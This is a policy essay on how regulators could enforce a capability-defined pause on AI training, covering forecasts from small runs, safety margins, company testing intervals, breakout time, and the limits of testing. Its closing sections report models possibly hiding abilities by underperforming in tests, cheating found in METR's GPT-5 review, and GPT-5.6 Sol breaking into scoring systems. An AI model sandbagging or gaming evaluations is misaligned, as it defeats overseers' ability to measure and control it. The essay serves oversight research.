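Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 models would succeed on 55% to 66% of the hacking tasks in Cybench and 54% to 87% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The lower figures assume a simple set-up and the higher ones the best set-ups known. Most of the 33-point range on SWE-bench Verified therefore comes from elicitation rather than training. On that benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. They warned that the forecasts might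 be too low because they ignored the gains from letting models think for longer.

OpenAI later found that frontier models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A regulator could therefore have had a perfectly accurate forecast of a model's score on the benchmark and still learned little about how well it repairs software.

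A calendar forecast over a longer period depends more on the assumption that nothing important changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends the trend in an overall capability score and forecasts a rise of 1.8 units in the three years to October 2028, twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It puts the yearly rate between 0.45 and 0.67 units. Multiplying by three gives a rise of about 1.35 to 2.0 units, assuming companies keep adding compute at the same pace.

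### Abilities the small models lack

If every small model scores zero on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate to a larger model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way to get one in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on the task and saw that performance began to improve earlier in pretraining than it did with only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used in fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began.

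They measured this with one series of open models, making the forecast from checkpoints with 3 billion weights and testing it on checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion. For each amount of fine-tuning data D, they estimated the pretraining loss E at which scores started to rise. These points fitted the curve E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt, to find the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should acquire the ability.

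On four standard tests, the forecast was very close to the loss at which the ability actually appeared. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on a set of school maths problems, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On the other two tests, it needed models trained with about half. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are far smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. On the maths problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

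All three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 failed a hard coding benchmark almost completely. The method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion weights, and probably between 250 and 500 billion, if Meta kept scaling up on the same data. Nobody has trained that model, so the prediction is untested.

The method has a further drawback when the ability is dangerous. It works because fine-tuning gives small models an ability they would otherwise lack. To forecast when models will be able to design a pathogen, a developer would have to fine-tune small models on pathogen design until some of them improved. One of those small models might then cross the threshold for dangerous capability.

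Another approach is to look inside the model during the run itself. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained tiny language models on invented languages and watched for a simple internal mechanism that attends to the previous word. This mechanism forms before a more useful one that lets a model copy repeated sequences. In 30 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the copying ability appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The first mechanism gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. Watching the loss gave 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump in copying ability had practically begun.

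Fifteen percent of Heron's three months of pretraining would be about two weeks, enough time to stop the run. Howe's warning held up in new runs with a wider model and with a different language. But he then built a language in which the early mechanism was useful on its own, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The warning gave a false alarm in all ten. A combined signal, which also required early signs of copying, gave no false alarms in these runs or in ten similar ones in the simpler language.

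This is one author's work on very small models, and the alarm depends on knowing which mechanism comes before a capability. Nobody has identified such a mechanism for attacking power grids or designing pathogens. In earlier experiments on a different kind of learning, Howe also found that an alarm tuned to avoid false positives under one training recipe stopped working when the recipe changed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes early progress on the narrower problem of forecasting whether a model will memorise a given passage of its training data. Researchers compared forecasts from small finished models with forecasts from early checkpoints of the large run, and worked out how best to divide a fixed computing budget.

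### Rare answers from a finished model

Tests can also miss a dangerous answer because it is rare. A company might test a model on a thousand questions, then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small test to forecast what will happen at the larger number. Each question has some probability of getting a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so they fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions in the small test and extended it.

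Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000 questions, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) later got less encouraging results when it applied a forecast of this type to eleven open models, starting from only 44 questions. For every model, the forecast was too low at some number of questions. At worst, it was too low by a factor of 5 for one of Google's Gemma 3 models and by a factor of 246 for the largest Gemma 3 model. The small starting sample must explain part of this error, since Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions.

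Jones and colleagues hold the model fixed and increase its use, so their method does not forecast what a larger training run will produce. It could still improve such forecasts. When the dangerous act is a short answer, a developer can often calculate its probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from two successes in a thousand attempts. That would make the weakest point in the example above much more reliable. The calculation is poorly suited to an attack that takes dozens of steps with tools.

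### Changes that break the curve

All of these forecasts treat the large run as a bigger copy of the small ones. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) applies that assumption to an extreme case. It explains Barnett and Besiroglu's argument that a model's loss determines how long its text can pass for human writing. If passing peer review counts as such a test, the standard scaling law gives the compute needed to write convincing scientific papers. Liu estimates the cost at about 200 years of world economic output.

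He concluded that the first such AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, but he didn't conclude that it was centuries away. A regulator who forgot that the calculation applied only to scaled-up GPTs would have taken it as proof that there was nothing to forecast.

A new architecture could break the condition. Snell and colleagues studied only transformers, the standard design for language models, and their models differed mainly in size and amount of data. They say it is not well understood whether a very different design would have the same abilities at the same loss.

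Changing the data has a similar effect. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the same open models trained on different text, and the second version began to do well on MMLU earlier. Their method correctly predicted which version would improve first, but only because they had fine-tuned small models from each. A developer with new data needs a new series of small runs and can't just adjust the old curve.

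Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is a particular problem for forecasts based on compute. A joint post by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT would sit far above other models on a chart of ability against compute, because the chart would leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Training on text written by a stronger model causes the same problem.

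Forecasts for reinforcement learning have a mixed record, but they work fairly well as long as the method stays the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to forecast the final result, and the forecast was close. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a curve for mathematical reasoning to models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and the curve predicted well how efficiently a model with 72 billion would learn. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results for agents in two test environments with up to a hundred times more compute. The predictions were much more accurate for a competitive rating than for the usual average reward, so the choice of score matters here, as it did in the dispute over emergence.

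Using small runs to choose between methods is riskier. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that methods that look better with a small budget can do worse with a large one, because each method has its own performance ceiling. A method that looked harmless in small tests could therefore become the strongest one at full size.

A curve fitted only to pretrained models will miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. To forecast Heron's capabilities, its developer would have had to give each small model a scaled-down version of Heron's two weeks of post-training. Even then, the small models might be too weak to benefit much from it.

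New tools arrive even later. Epoch AI points out that Claude Code makes the underlying Claude model a much better programmer with hardly any extra training. A developer making a forecast in March can test its small models with the best tools available then, but not with tools that nobody has written yet. If users equip the large model with new software in December, the March forecast won't describe the system they are using.

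### Experts against outcomes

Regulators could also ask people for forecasts, though the results so far are not reassuring, at least for biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

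The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect models to match virologists on a virology test until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while experts averaged about 22% even with internet access and questions from their own specialities. Most participants' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late for an ability that they said would raise biosecurity risk.

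The forecasters misjudged what models could already do more than what they would do in the future. A biologist who had not watched a model work through the test had little reason to know how good it was, and the generalist forecasters did no better. Both groups might have made a smaller mistake if they had first seen the results of small models. But a regulator relying on their judgement would have cleared o3 on this ability, and then learned from the test that the judgement was out of date.

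In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar error, saying that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. These errors are all underestimates, which are the most harmful kind of forecasting error for a pause.

Benchmark forecasts also need to be linked to harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring in human trials how much older models helped people do harmful things, then fitting a formula that predicts this help from public benchmark scores. Evaluators would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the formula predicted help above a set level. This would save months of testing, but the formula is based on existing models, and any fault in the benchmarks would affect its predictions.

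### A forecast as a condition for starting

A law could require a developer to file a forecast before a large run and block the run if the forecast crosses the capability threshold. OpenAI has taken a voluntary step in this direction with its rule that a forecast of Critical capability is enough to trigger extra safeguards. The law would have to set an acceptable chance of error, which depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

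A false alarm stops a run that would have stayed below the capability threshold. The developer loses time and a useful model, and the public loses the model's benefits. A miss permits a run that crosses the threshold. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, a regulator should refuse any run whose chance of crossing the threshold is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is about 5%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%, and no forecasting method has a long enough record to support a probability that small.

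Strict limits also produce many false alarms. Suppose developers propose 100 runs, of which ten would cross the line, and the forecast catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags a fifth of the others. The regulator would block 27 runs, 18 of which would have stayed below the line, and would still allow one that crossed it. Companies would have some reason to complain about the 18, but nobody could tell which runs they were, because the models would never have been trained.

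It is hard to measure how often a forecast of a large run raises a false alarm, because a frontier company can't train 20 giant models to check. Howe measured the rate for his method by deliberately training models that could not acquire the ability. His combined signal raised no false alarms in 20 such runs, but that result is still statistically compatible with a rate of about one in seven. A frontier company could test its method on many smaller runs, using 10^22 FLOP runs to forecast 10^24 FLOP runs, and hope that the error stays the same size at larger scales.

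*Declare and Justify* (2024) suggests that developers should have to state the assumptions behind their forecasts. In particular, they would have to defend the claims that a milder, measurable ability must appear before the dangerous one, and that enough compute separates the two for a test to catch the milder one first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains how either claim can fail. A model may gain the dangerous ability without the milder one, or so soon after it that no test is run in between.

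*Declare and Justify* also warns that dangerous models may be only a few generations away, so a forecaster may not have time to build a track record. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) asks evaluators to design tests whose results change predictably as models grow. Such tests would suit a licensing rule, as long as evaluators don't choose an easily predicted test over one that measures the danger.

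The evidence supports treating planned runs differently according to what the developer already knows.

| Planned run | Record of forecasts | What a licence could reasonably allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old recipe, and small models sometimes succeed at the forbidden task | OpenAI forecast one coding measure across a thousandfold gap | A large step up, if the whole range of the forecast is below the line |
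| Old recipe, and small models always fail | Snell and colleagues managed a gap of about two to four times | A step of two to four times, followed by new tests |
| New design, data or training method | Old curves may not apply | Small runs only, until the developer has a new curve |

Scaling up in small steps need not be too expensive. If a developer works up to 10^26 FLOP by training separate models, each with four times the compute of the last, the smaller models add about a third to the compute of the final run. If each model has twice the compute of the last, they roughly double the total. Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single run worked as well for their forecasts as separate models did, so a developer might instead pause one run at those checkpoints, test the model, and continue, using much less extra compute.

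The intermediate model also improves the forecast considerably. In the earlier example, the line predicted a 21% success rate at 10^25 FLOP. If the developer trained that model and found 35%, a new line through the last two models would give 85% at 10^26, and the regulator could refuse the full run with some confidence. If it found 15%, the new forecast would be 37%, and the case for permitting the full run would be stronger.

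A developer would have a reason to make its small models look weak, because a low score at 10^24 FLOP would get it permission to train at 10^26. It could use poor prompts, or train the small models without data it planned to add later. A regulator would therefore have to require the same data and the same elicitation effort in every run, and treat an unexplained departure from the filed forecast as a reason to stop training. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study of how much language models help novices in the laboratory, forecasters stated in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of the danger. A licence could bind a developer in the same way, by specifying beforehand which checkpoint results would end the run.

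Even a well-run system would favour companies that scale up old methods over those that try new ones, because only old methods have scaling curves to show. That may be acceptable, or even welcome, in a pause, because forecasts fail for new methods. But it would also burden safer designs, which are new methods too.

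## How far below the line would training have to stop?

Forecasts can be wrong, so a developer working under a capability-defined pause would also have to test the model during training. The usual way is to save a checkpoint and test a copy of it. If the copy can carry out the forbidden attack, the developer has broken the rule before finding out. Training therefore has to stop at some lower level, and the distance between that level and the line is the safety margin.

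A model partway through pretraining can predict text, but it follows instructions badly and can't use tools reliably. Evaluators have to fine-tune a copy of it before they can learn much from it. Anthropic promised to do this during large training runs when it introduced its safety policy in September 2023. It warned that the copy might still do worse than the finished model because it would not have gone through slower stages of training. It also said a company can overshoot a level it means to stay under because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time.

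### What the margin has to cover

A model's ability grows between one test and the next, and it goes on growing while evaluators work on the results. The test may miss some of what the model can do, and the score may be off by chance. After training, people may add tools or methods that make the model more capable. If ability doubles every d months, these parts combine as

margin = 2^((t + r) / d) × m × e × g

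where t is the number of months between tests, r is the number of months a test takes, m is the factor by which the test understates the model's ability, e allows for measurement error, and g is the gain added after training. A developer must stop when measured ability reaches the line divided by the margin. In time, the margin equals t + r + d × log2(m × e × g) months of progress.

The formula needs a measure of ability that can keep doubling. The length of the tasks a model can finish works better than a percentage score, which can't double once it passes 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later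 estimates fall in between. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

Suppose ability doubles every four months, a developer tests every two months, and evaluators need another month to reach a result. Three months then pass between the last clear test and the next result, and ability grows 2^(3/4), or about 1.7 times. Nobody has measured the other factors well enough to fix them, so their values here are assumptions. If the test misses half of the model's ability and measurement error accounts for another factor of 2, the margin is 1.7 × 2 × 2, or nearly 7, leaving aside gains after training. That is about 11 months of progress, with three months for the wait and four for each of the two doublings.

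If the line were at tasks that take a person 40 hours, training would have to stop once a model could do tasks that take about six. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours three months later. A developer with this margin would have had to stop between the two models, even though both were far below 40 hours. A six-hour limit does have the advantage of being measurable, whereas METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable.

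The margin depends heavily on how fast ability grows. The table keeps the three-month gap and the two assumed factors of 2.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Margin | Months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4x | 5.5x | 16 |
| Four months | 1.7x | 6.7x | 11 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0x | 8.1x | 9 |
| One month (assumed) | 8x | 32x | 5 |

The table includes a one-month row because METR's doubling times describe successive models from the whole industry, and a single model can improve much faster during its own training. Heron went from failing every grid attack to succeeding in six out of ten within two weeks, and AISI saw Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a long network attack double between checkpoints tested a month apart. Neither result is a doubling of task length, but both suggest that a regulator who applies the industry's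 rate to a single run could set the margin much too small.

Frequent testing helps most when growth is fast. Cutting the gap from three months to one reduces the margin in the last row from 32x to 8x, but at a four-month doubling time it reduces the margin only from 6.7x to 4.8x. Even instant, continuous testing would leave a margin of 4x, which comes entirely from the two assumed factors.

Multiplying all the factors together is pessimistic, since it assumes that every error goes the wrong way at once. Measurement error is as likely to make a model look too strong as too weak, so a regulator willing to accept some risk could shrink the factor for it. But missed ability nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, because a test can fail to bring out an ability the model has but can't easily bring out one it lacks.

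### How often companies have tested

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest attempt by a company to put numbers on this margin. Anthropic promised to test for the next dangerous level after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute that would be needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level.

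The sixfold buffer makes sense in a simple training run. Suppose effective compute rises at a steady rate, and a model is just short of the warning level when evaluators test it on day 15. By day 60, when the next test is due, its effective compute is four times as high. If training continues while evaluators work, effective compute reaches six times the warning level on day 90, so they have 30 days. Growth alone uses up the whole buffer (4 × 1.5 = 6), leaving no margin for abilities the tests missed or for measurement error.

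Anthropic allowed for those errors in other ways. It counted a model as dangerous if further post-training costing less than 1% of the original training could make it so. It also counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded just 10% of the time. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses ninefold yearly growth in effective compute as an example, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about ten months. This is close to the 11 months in the worked example, though the two figures cover different things.

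If a test triggered, the policy let Anthropic write new tests, update the policy and resume training, as long as it decided that the buffer had been larger than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous. That is sensible for a company learning how to test, but a regulator would not want to leave the decision to the company whose training run had just stopped.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to its rule. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, partly because it thought capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but it conceded that it could not confidently predict the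 buffer with its techniques.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Under the formula, three more months at a four-month doubling time multiply the margin by 1.7. To keep the margin the same, better tests would have to cut the factor for missed ability from 2 to about 1.2. Anthropic may have been right that rushed tests miss that much, but it published no measurement.

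Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, kept the fourfold trigger and allowed about a month to finish testing and decide. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than another fourfold rise. The company tracked effective compute during pretraining but counted gains from fine-tuning and better prompting in calendar months, because it had no way to measure them. These rules would have missed Heron's post-training, which added only a sixth to its raw compute and took two weeks, too little to reach either a fourfold rise in operations or a six-month limit.

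The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets no testing interval in terms of compute. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also commits to a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Most of these duties depend on a model being in use, so a developer could not use them to decide when to halt a training run.

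Other companies have chosen different intervals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report on how a US government AI project might be run safely, put OpenAI's interval at a twofold rise in effective compute and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold rise. Companies often revise these rules, so both figures may be out of date. The table shows what each interval would mean in a 90-day run where effective compute rises steadily and the last test falls just after a full interval.

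| Rise between tests | Company | Share of the run since the previous test | Days since the previous test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | OpenAI, as reported in 2025 | 50% | 45 |
| 4x | Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | 75% | 68 |
| 6x | Google DeepMind, as reported in 2025 | 83% | 75 |

If tests are scheduled by multiples of compute, the gaps between them grow as the run goes on and are widest when the model is most capable. A regulator would need a shorter interval near the line, and Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher danger levels might warrant a test at every doubling.

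Hastings-Woodhouse recommends using three triggers together: a regular date such as every quarter, a set rise in effective compute, and the appearance of any ability on a list. She also recommends keeping a significant gap between the level a team must report and the level at which it must pause, which would serve as a safety margin.

OpenAI's two capability levels could serve in this way, since a model normally reaches High before Critical. In February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If OpenAI had been under a pause with the line at Critical, and had used High as its signal to stop, the signal would have come about six months before this announcement, five months less than the example's margin. OpenAI didn't have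 to stop at High, which requires only safeguards before release.

### What people can add after training

The margin of nearly 7x leaves out gains made after training, which could be larger than everything it includes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of these gains by converting them into training compute. It takes a model with some improvement, such as access to a calculator, and estimates how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to do equally well. If that model would need five times as much, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

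Most of the measurable methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for these methods typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Method | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
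| Chain of thought: prompting a model to reason step by step | About 9x on several tests | None | Up to 10x |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on a maths test | 0.05% | 200x |
| LATS: a program that lets a model try, check and revise its work | Over 10x on a programming test | None | About 80x |

A single typical method would therefore have used up most or all of Anthropic's sixfold buffer. For Heron, 1% of pretraining is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $600,000 at MIRI's price. An attacker who had stolen the model could afford this compute much more easily than the full pretraining run.

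These estimates are rough, and several biases make them too high. Davidson and colleagues took results from the papers that introduced the methods instead of running their own experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had reason to pick tests where their methods did well. Some gains look large only because extra compute hardly helps with the task. For one maths test, Davidson and colleagues' method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they found some of their figures implausibly high. When they checked step-by-step reasoning on newer models, the gain was smaller. They also expect that combining several methods yields much less than the product of their separate gains.

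Newer evidence suggests that post-training has since become more powerful. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI trained further with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of competition maths problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. Tools can add further gains, as OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with them than without.

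A developer can include most of these gains in its tests by fully post-training each checkpoint and giving it the best tools available. The margin has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a later 5x gain equals about nine months of progress. Adding it to the example raises the margin from 11 months to about 20, or from nearly 7x to about 30x in task length. The larger margin is a rough upper limit, because many gains help with only one kind of task and a method the evaluators knew about but failed to use already counts as missed ability.

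The margin a regulator should require depends on who will hold the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer that watches how people use its model can block risky additions, and so needs a smaller margin. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer block them, and people can go on improving the model for years. A rule could therefore set a larger margin for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish than for one that will stay on its own servers.

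### Setting the line by breakout time

All of this protects against honest mistakes, but a regulator also has to worry about a team that starts from a legal model and trains it further in secret. Nuclear arms control deals with a similar risk by using breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited its enrichment programme to keep its breakout time to at least a year, so that other governments could notice and react. A regulator could define the line for AI in the same way, as the most capable model from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need some minimum time to reach a dangerous one.

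If the team's ability doubles every d months, its breakout time from a line L to a dangerous level D is d × log2(D / L). Suppose, purely as an assumption, that models become gravely dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person 1,000 hours.

| Breakout time | Line if ability doubles every four months | Line if chip limits slow doubling to 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 125 hours | 500 hours |
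| Two years | 16 hours | 250 hours |
| Three years | 2 hours | 125 hours |

The table shows the main strength of the idea, that it connects the line to the time inspectors and governments need. If they would take six months to detect cheating and another six to agree on a response, a breakout time of eight months is too short, however harmless the permitted models are. The idea also lets negotiators trade tighter chip controls for a higher line, since a regulator with tight control over chips could permit much more capable models than one with weak control.

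One version of the idea targets a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure will be at least one. Without chip limits, that could require large sacrifices. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 3.6 hours in August 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more in early 2026. With the assumed danger level, a three-year target would mean destroying the weights of models that people use every day. Even that wouldn't push everyone back to two hours, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. The best downloadable model therefore limits how long the breakout time can be.

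The larger difficulty is estimating how long a secret team would take. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half quicker to produce. But AI models help researchers build their successors, so setting the line higher would also shorten each step beyond it. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at four months, the 24 months in the table would shrink to about 19. Nobody has observed a secret team attempting this, and the estimate would depend on forecasts of large training runs, which are already weak for openly trained models.

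The regulator would also have to lower the line or tighten the limits on chips if someone published a training method that cut the time to a dangerous model by a third. Companies could then lose models that were legal when they trained them, so they would have an incentive to argue that the new method was less useful than the regulator thought.

A longer breakout time also makes an honest mistake less serious. If the line is two years from danger and a developer overshoots it by 11 months of progress, 13 months remain. A regulator might then accept a smaller safety margin than it would if the line marked the danger itself, as long as the developer gave up the model quickly and nobody had stolen it.

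## Can testing show that a model is below the line?

A safety margin is a distance below a measured level, so it is only as reliable as the measurement. Testers can show fairly easily that a model is above the line, but showing that it is below is much harder. Once Heron had carried out six of its ten grid attacks, testers only had to check that the successes were genuine. A failed attempt, by contrast, proves only that the model did not succeed with those prompts, tools and budget, and somebody with better tools may succeed with the same model a week later.

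Statistics can deal with the part of this problem that comes from chance. If a model succeeds with probability p at each attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After ten straight failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after a hundred, 3%.

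Even a 3% chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if an attacker can retry, because 50 unnoticed attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. To be confident that the chance of any success in 50 attempts is below 5%, testers would need to see about 2,900 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget that Anterola and colleagues set for their cyber minimum, one such test of one model would take about 290 billion tokens.

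### Turning failures into an upper bound

To show that a model is below the line, a tester has to put as much work into elicitation, or drawing out the model's best performance, as an adversary would. The aim is a defensible upper bound on what anyone could get the model to do with a stated amount of money, time and skill.

The tester starts with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals reflect the model's safeguards rather than its ability. Then the tester adds the best available tools, lets the model think at length and retry many times, and fine-tunes a copy of it on similar tasks. After each round, the tester reads the records of failed attempts to find out why they failed. The tester learns a good deal about the model if it misunderstood the basics of how a grid works, but almost nothing if a tool crashed, which is easy to fix. The tester can reasonably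 stop when several different improvements in a row have failed to raise the score.

Suppose the law forbids any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at a grid attack. Inspectors retest Heron's last pretraining checkpoint, which had failed the developer's own test.

| What the inspectors do | Successes | True success rate, with 95% confidence | Apparent verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
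| Repeat the developer's test | 0 of 10 | At most 26% | Unclear |
| Make more attempts | 0 of 100 | At most 3% | Below the line |
| Repair a tool that was cutting off long outputs | 2 of 100 | At most 6% | Below the line |
| Fine-tune a copy on using software tools | 19 of 100 | At least 12% | Above the line |

The 3% limit was calculated correctly, but it applied to what Heron could do with a faulty tool and no practice, and the law was not about performance under those conditions.

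Testers can put an upper bound on an attack's success rate with less work by testing a single step instead of the whole attack. Suppose an attack cannot work without one particular step, and the model fails that step 300 times in a row even when testers give it everything it needs from the earlier steps. The whole attack can then succeed at most about 1% of the time. This bound holds only if the attack needs that step, and a capable model may find a way around it.

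METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included checks of this general kind. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that staff used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's word, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

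### When a model may be holding back

The discussion so far assumes that a model performs as well as it can in tests. But models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently or underperform. Stelling and colleagues say that methods from older industries may not be enough, partly because AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities.

If a model does hold back, the formula for the upper bound stops working because it assumes the attempts are independent. A model that underperforms on the first attempt will probably do so on the hundredth, so a hundred failures are little more evidence than one. A finding of "below" then holds only if the model tried, while a finding of "above" still stands because a model can't succeed at something it is unable to do. Testers can collect evidence about whether the model tried, as METR did with GPT-5, but that evidence is less direct than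 a score. Reviewing the model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reflects what drives its behavior.

The possibility that a model is hiding abilities matters more as models improve. A model that struggles to finish a ten-minute task is unlikely to be hiding the ability to attack power grids. As models get closer to a dangerous level, they are also more likely to be good at recognising tests, so the results are most doubtful in the cases where the regulator most needs an answer.

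### Different set-ups, different results

Even when a model tries its best, the result depends on choices that testers make. The table gives four examples, all from 2026.

| Model and test | What differs | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | The harness that connects the model to the puzzles | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | How METR scored attempts in which the model cheated | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
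| Best public models in early 2026, METR's time horizon | Whether the model must succeed 50% or 80% of the time | About 12 hours or 1.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR's time horizon | Nothing, this is the statistical uncertainty | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Astra's lower score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, which is right for ranking them. The higher score is more relevant to a pause, because anyone who wanted to misuse Astra would choose the harness in which it performed best. If the line had been set at 80%, an inspector using the standard harness would have judged Astra to be below it.

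For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure isn't obviously the right one. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The first figure is far below the 40-hour line used as an example earlier, and the second is far above it. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. A model that cheated on a task never showed whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Some forms of cheating, such as breaking into the scoring system, are also evidence of an ability that a pause might forbid.

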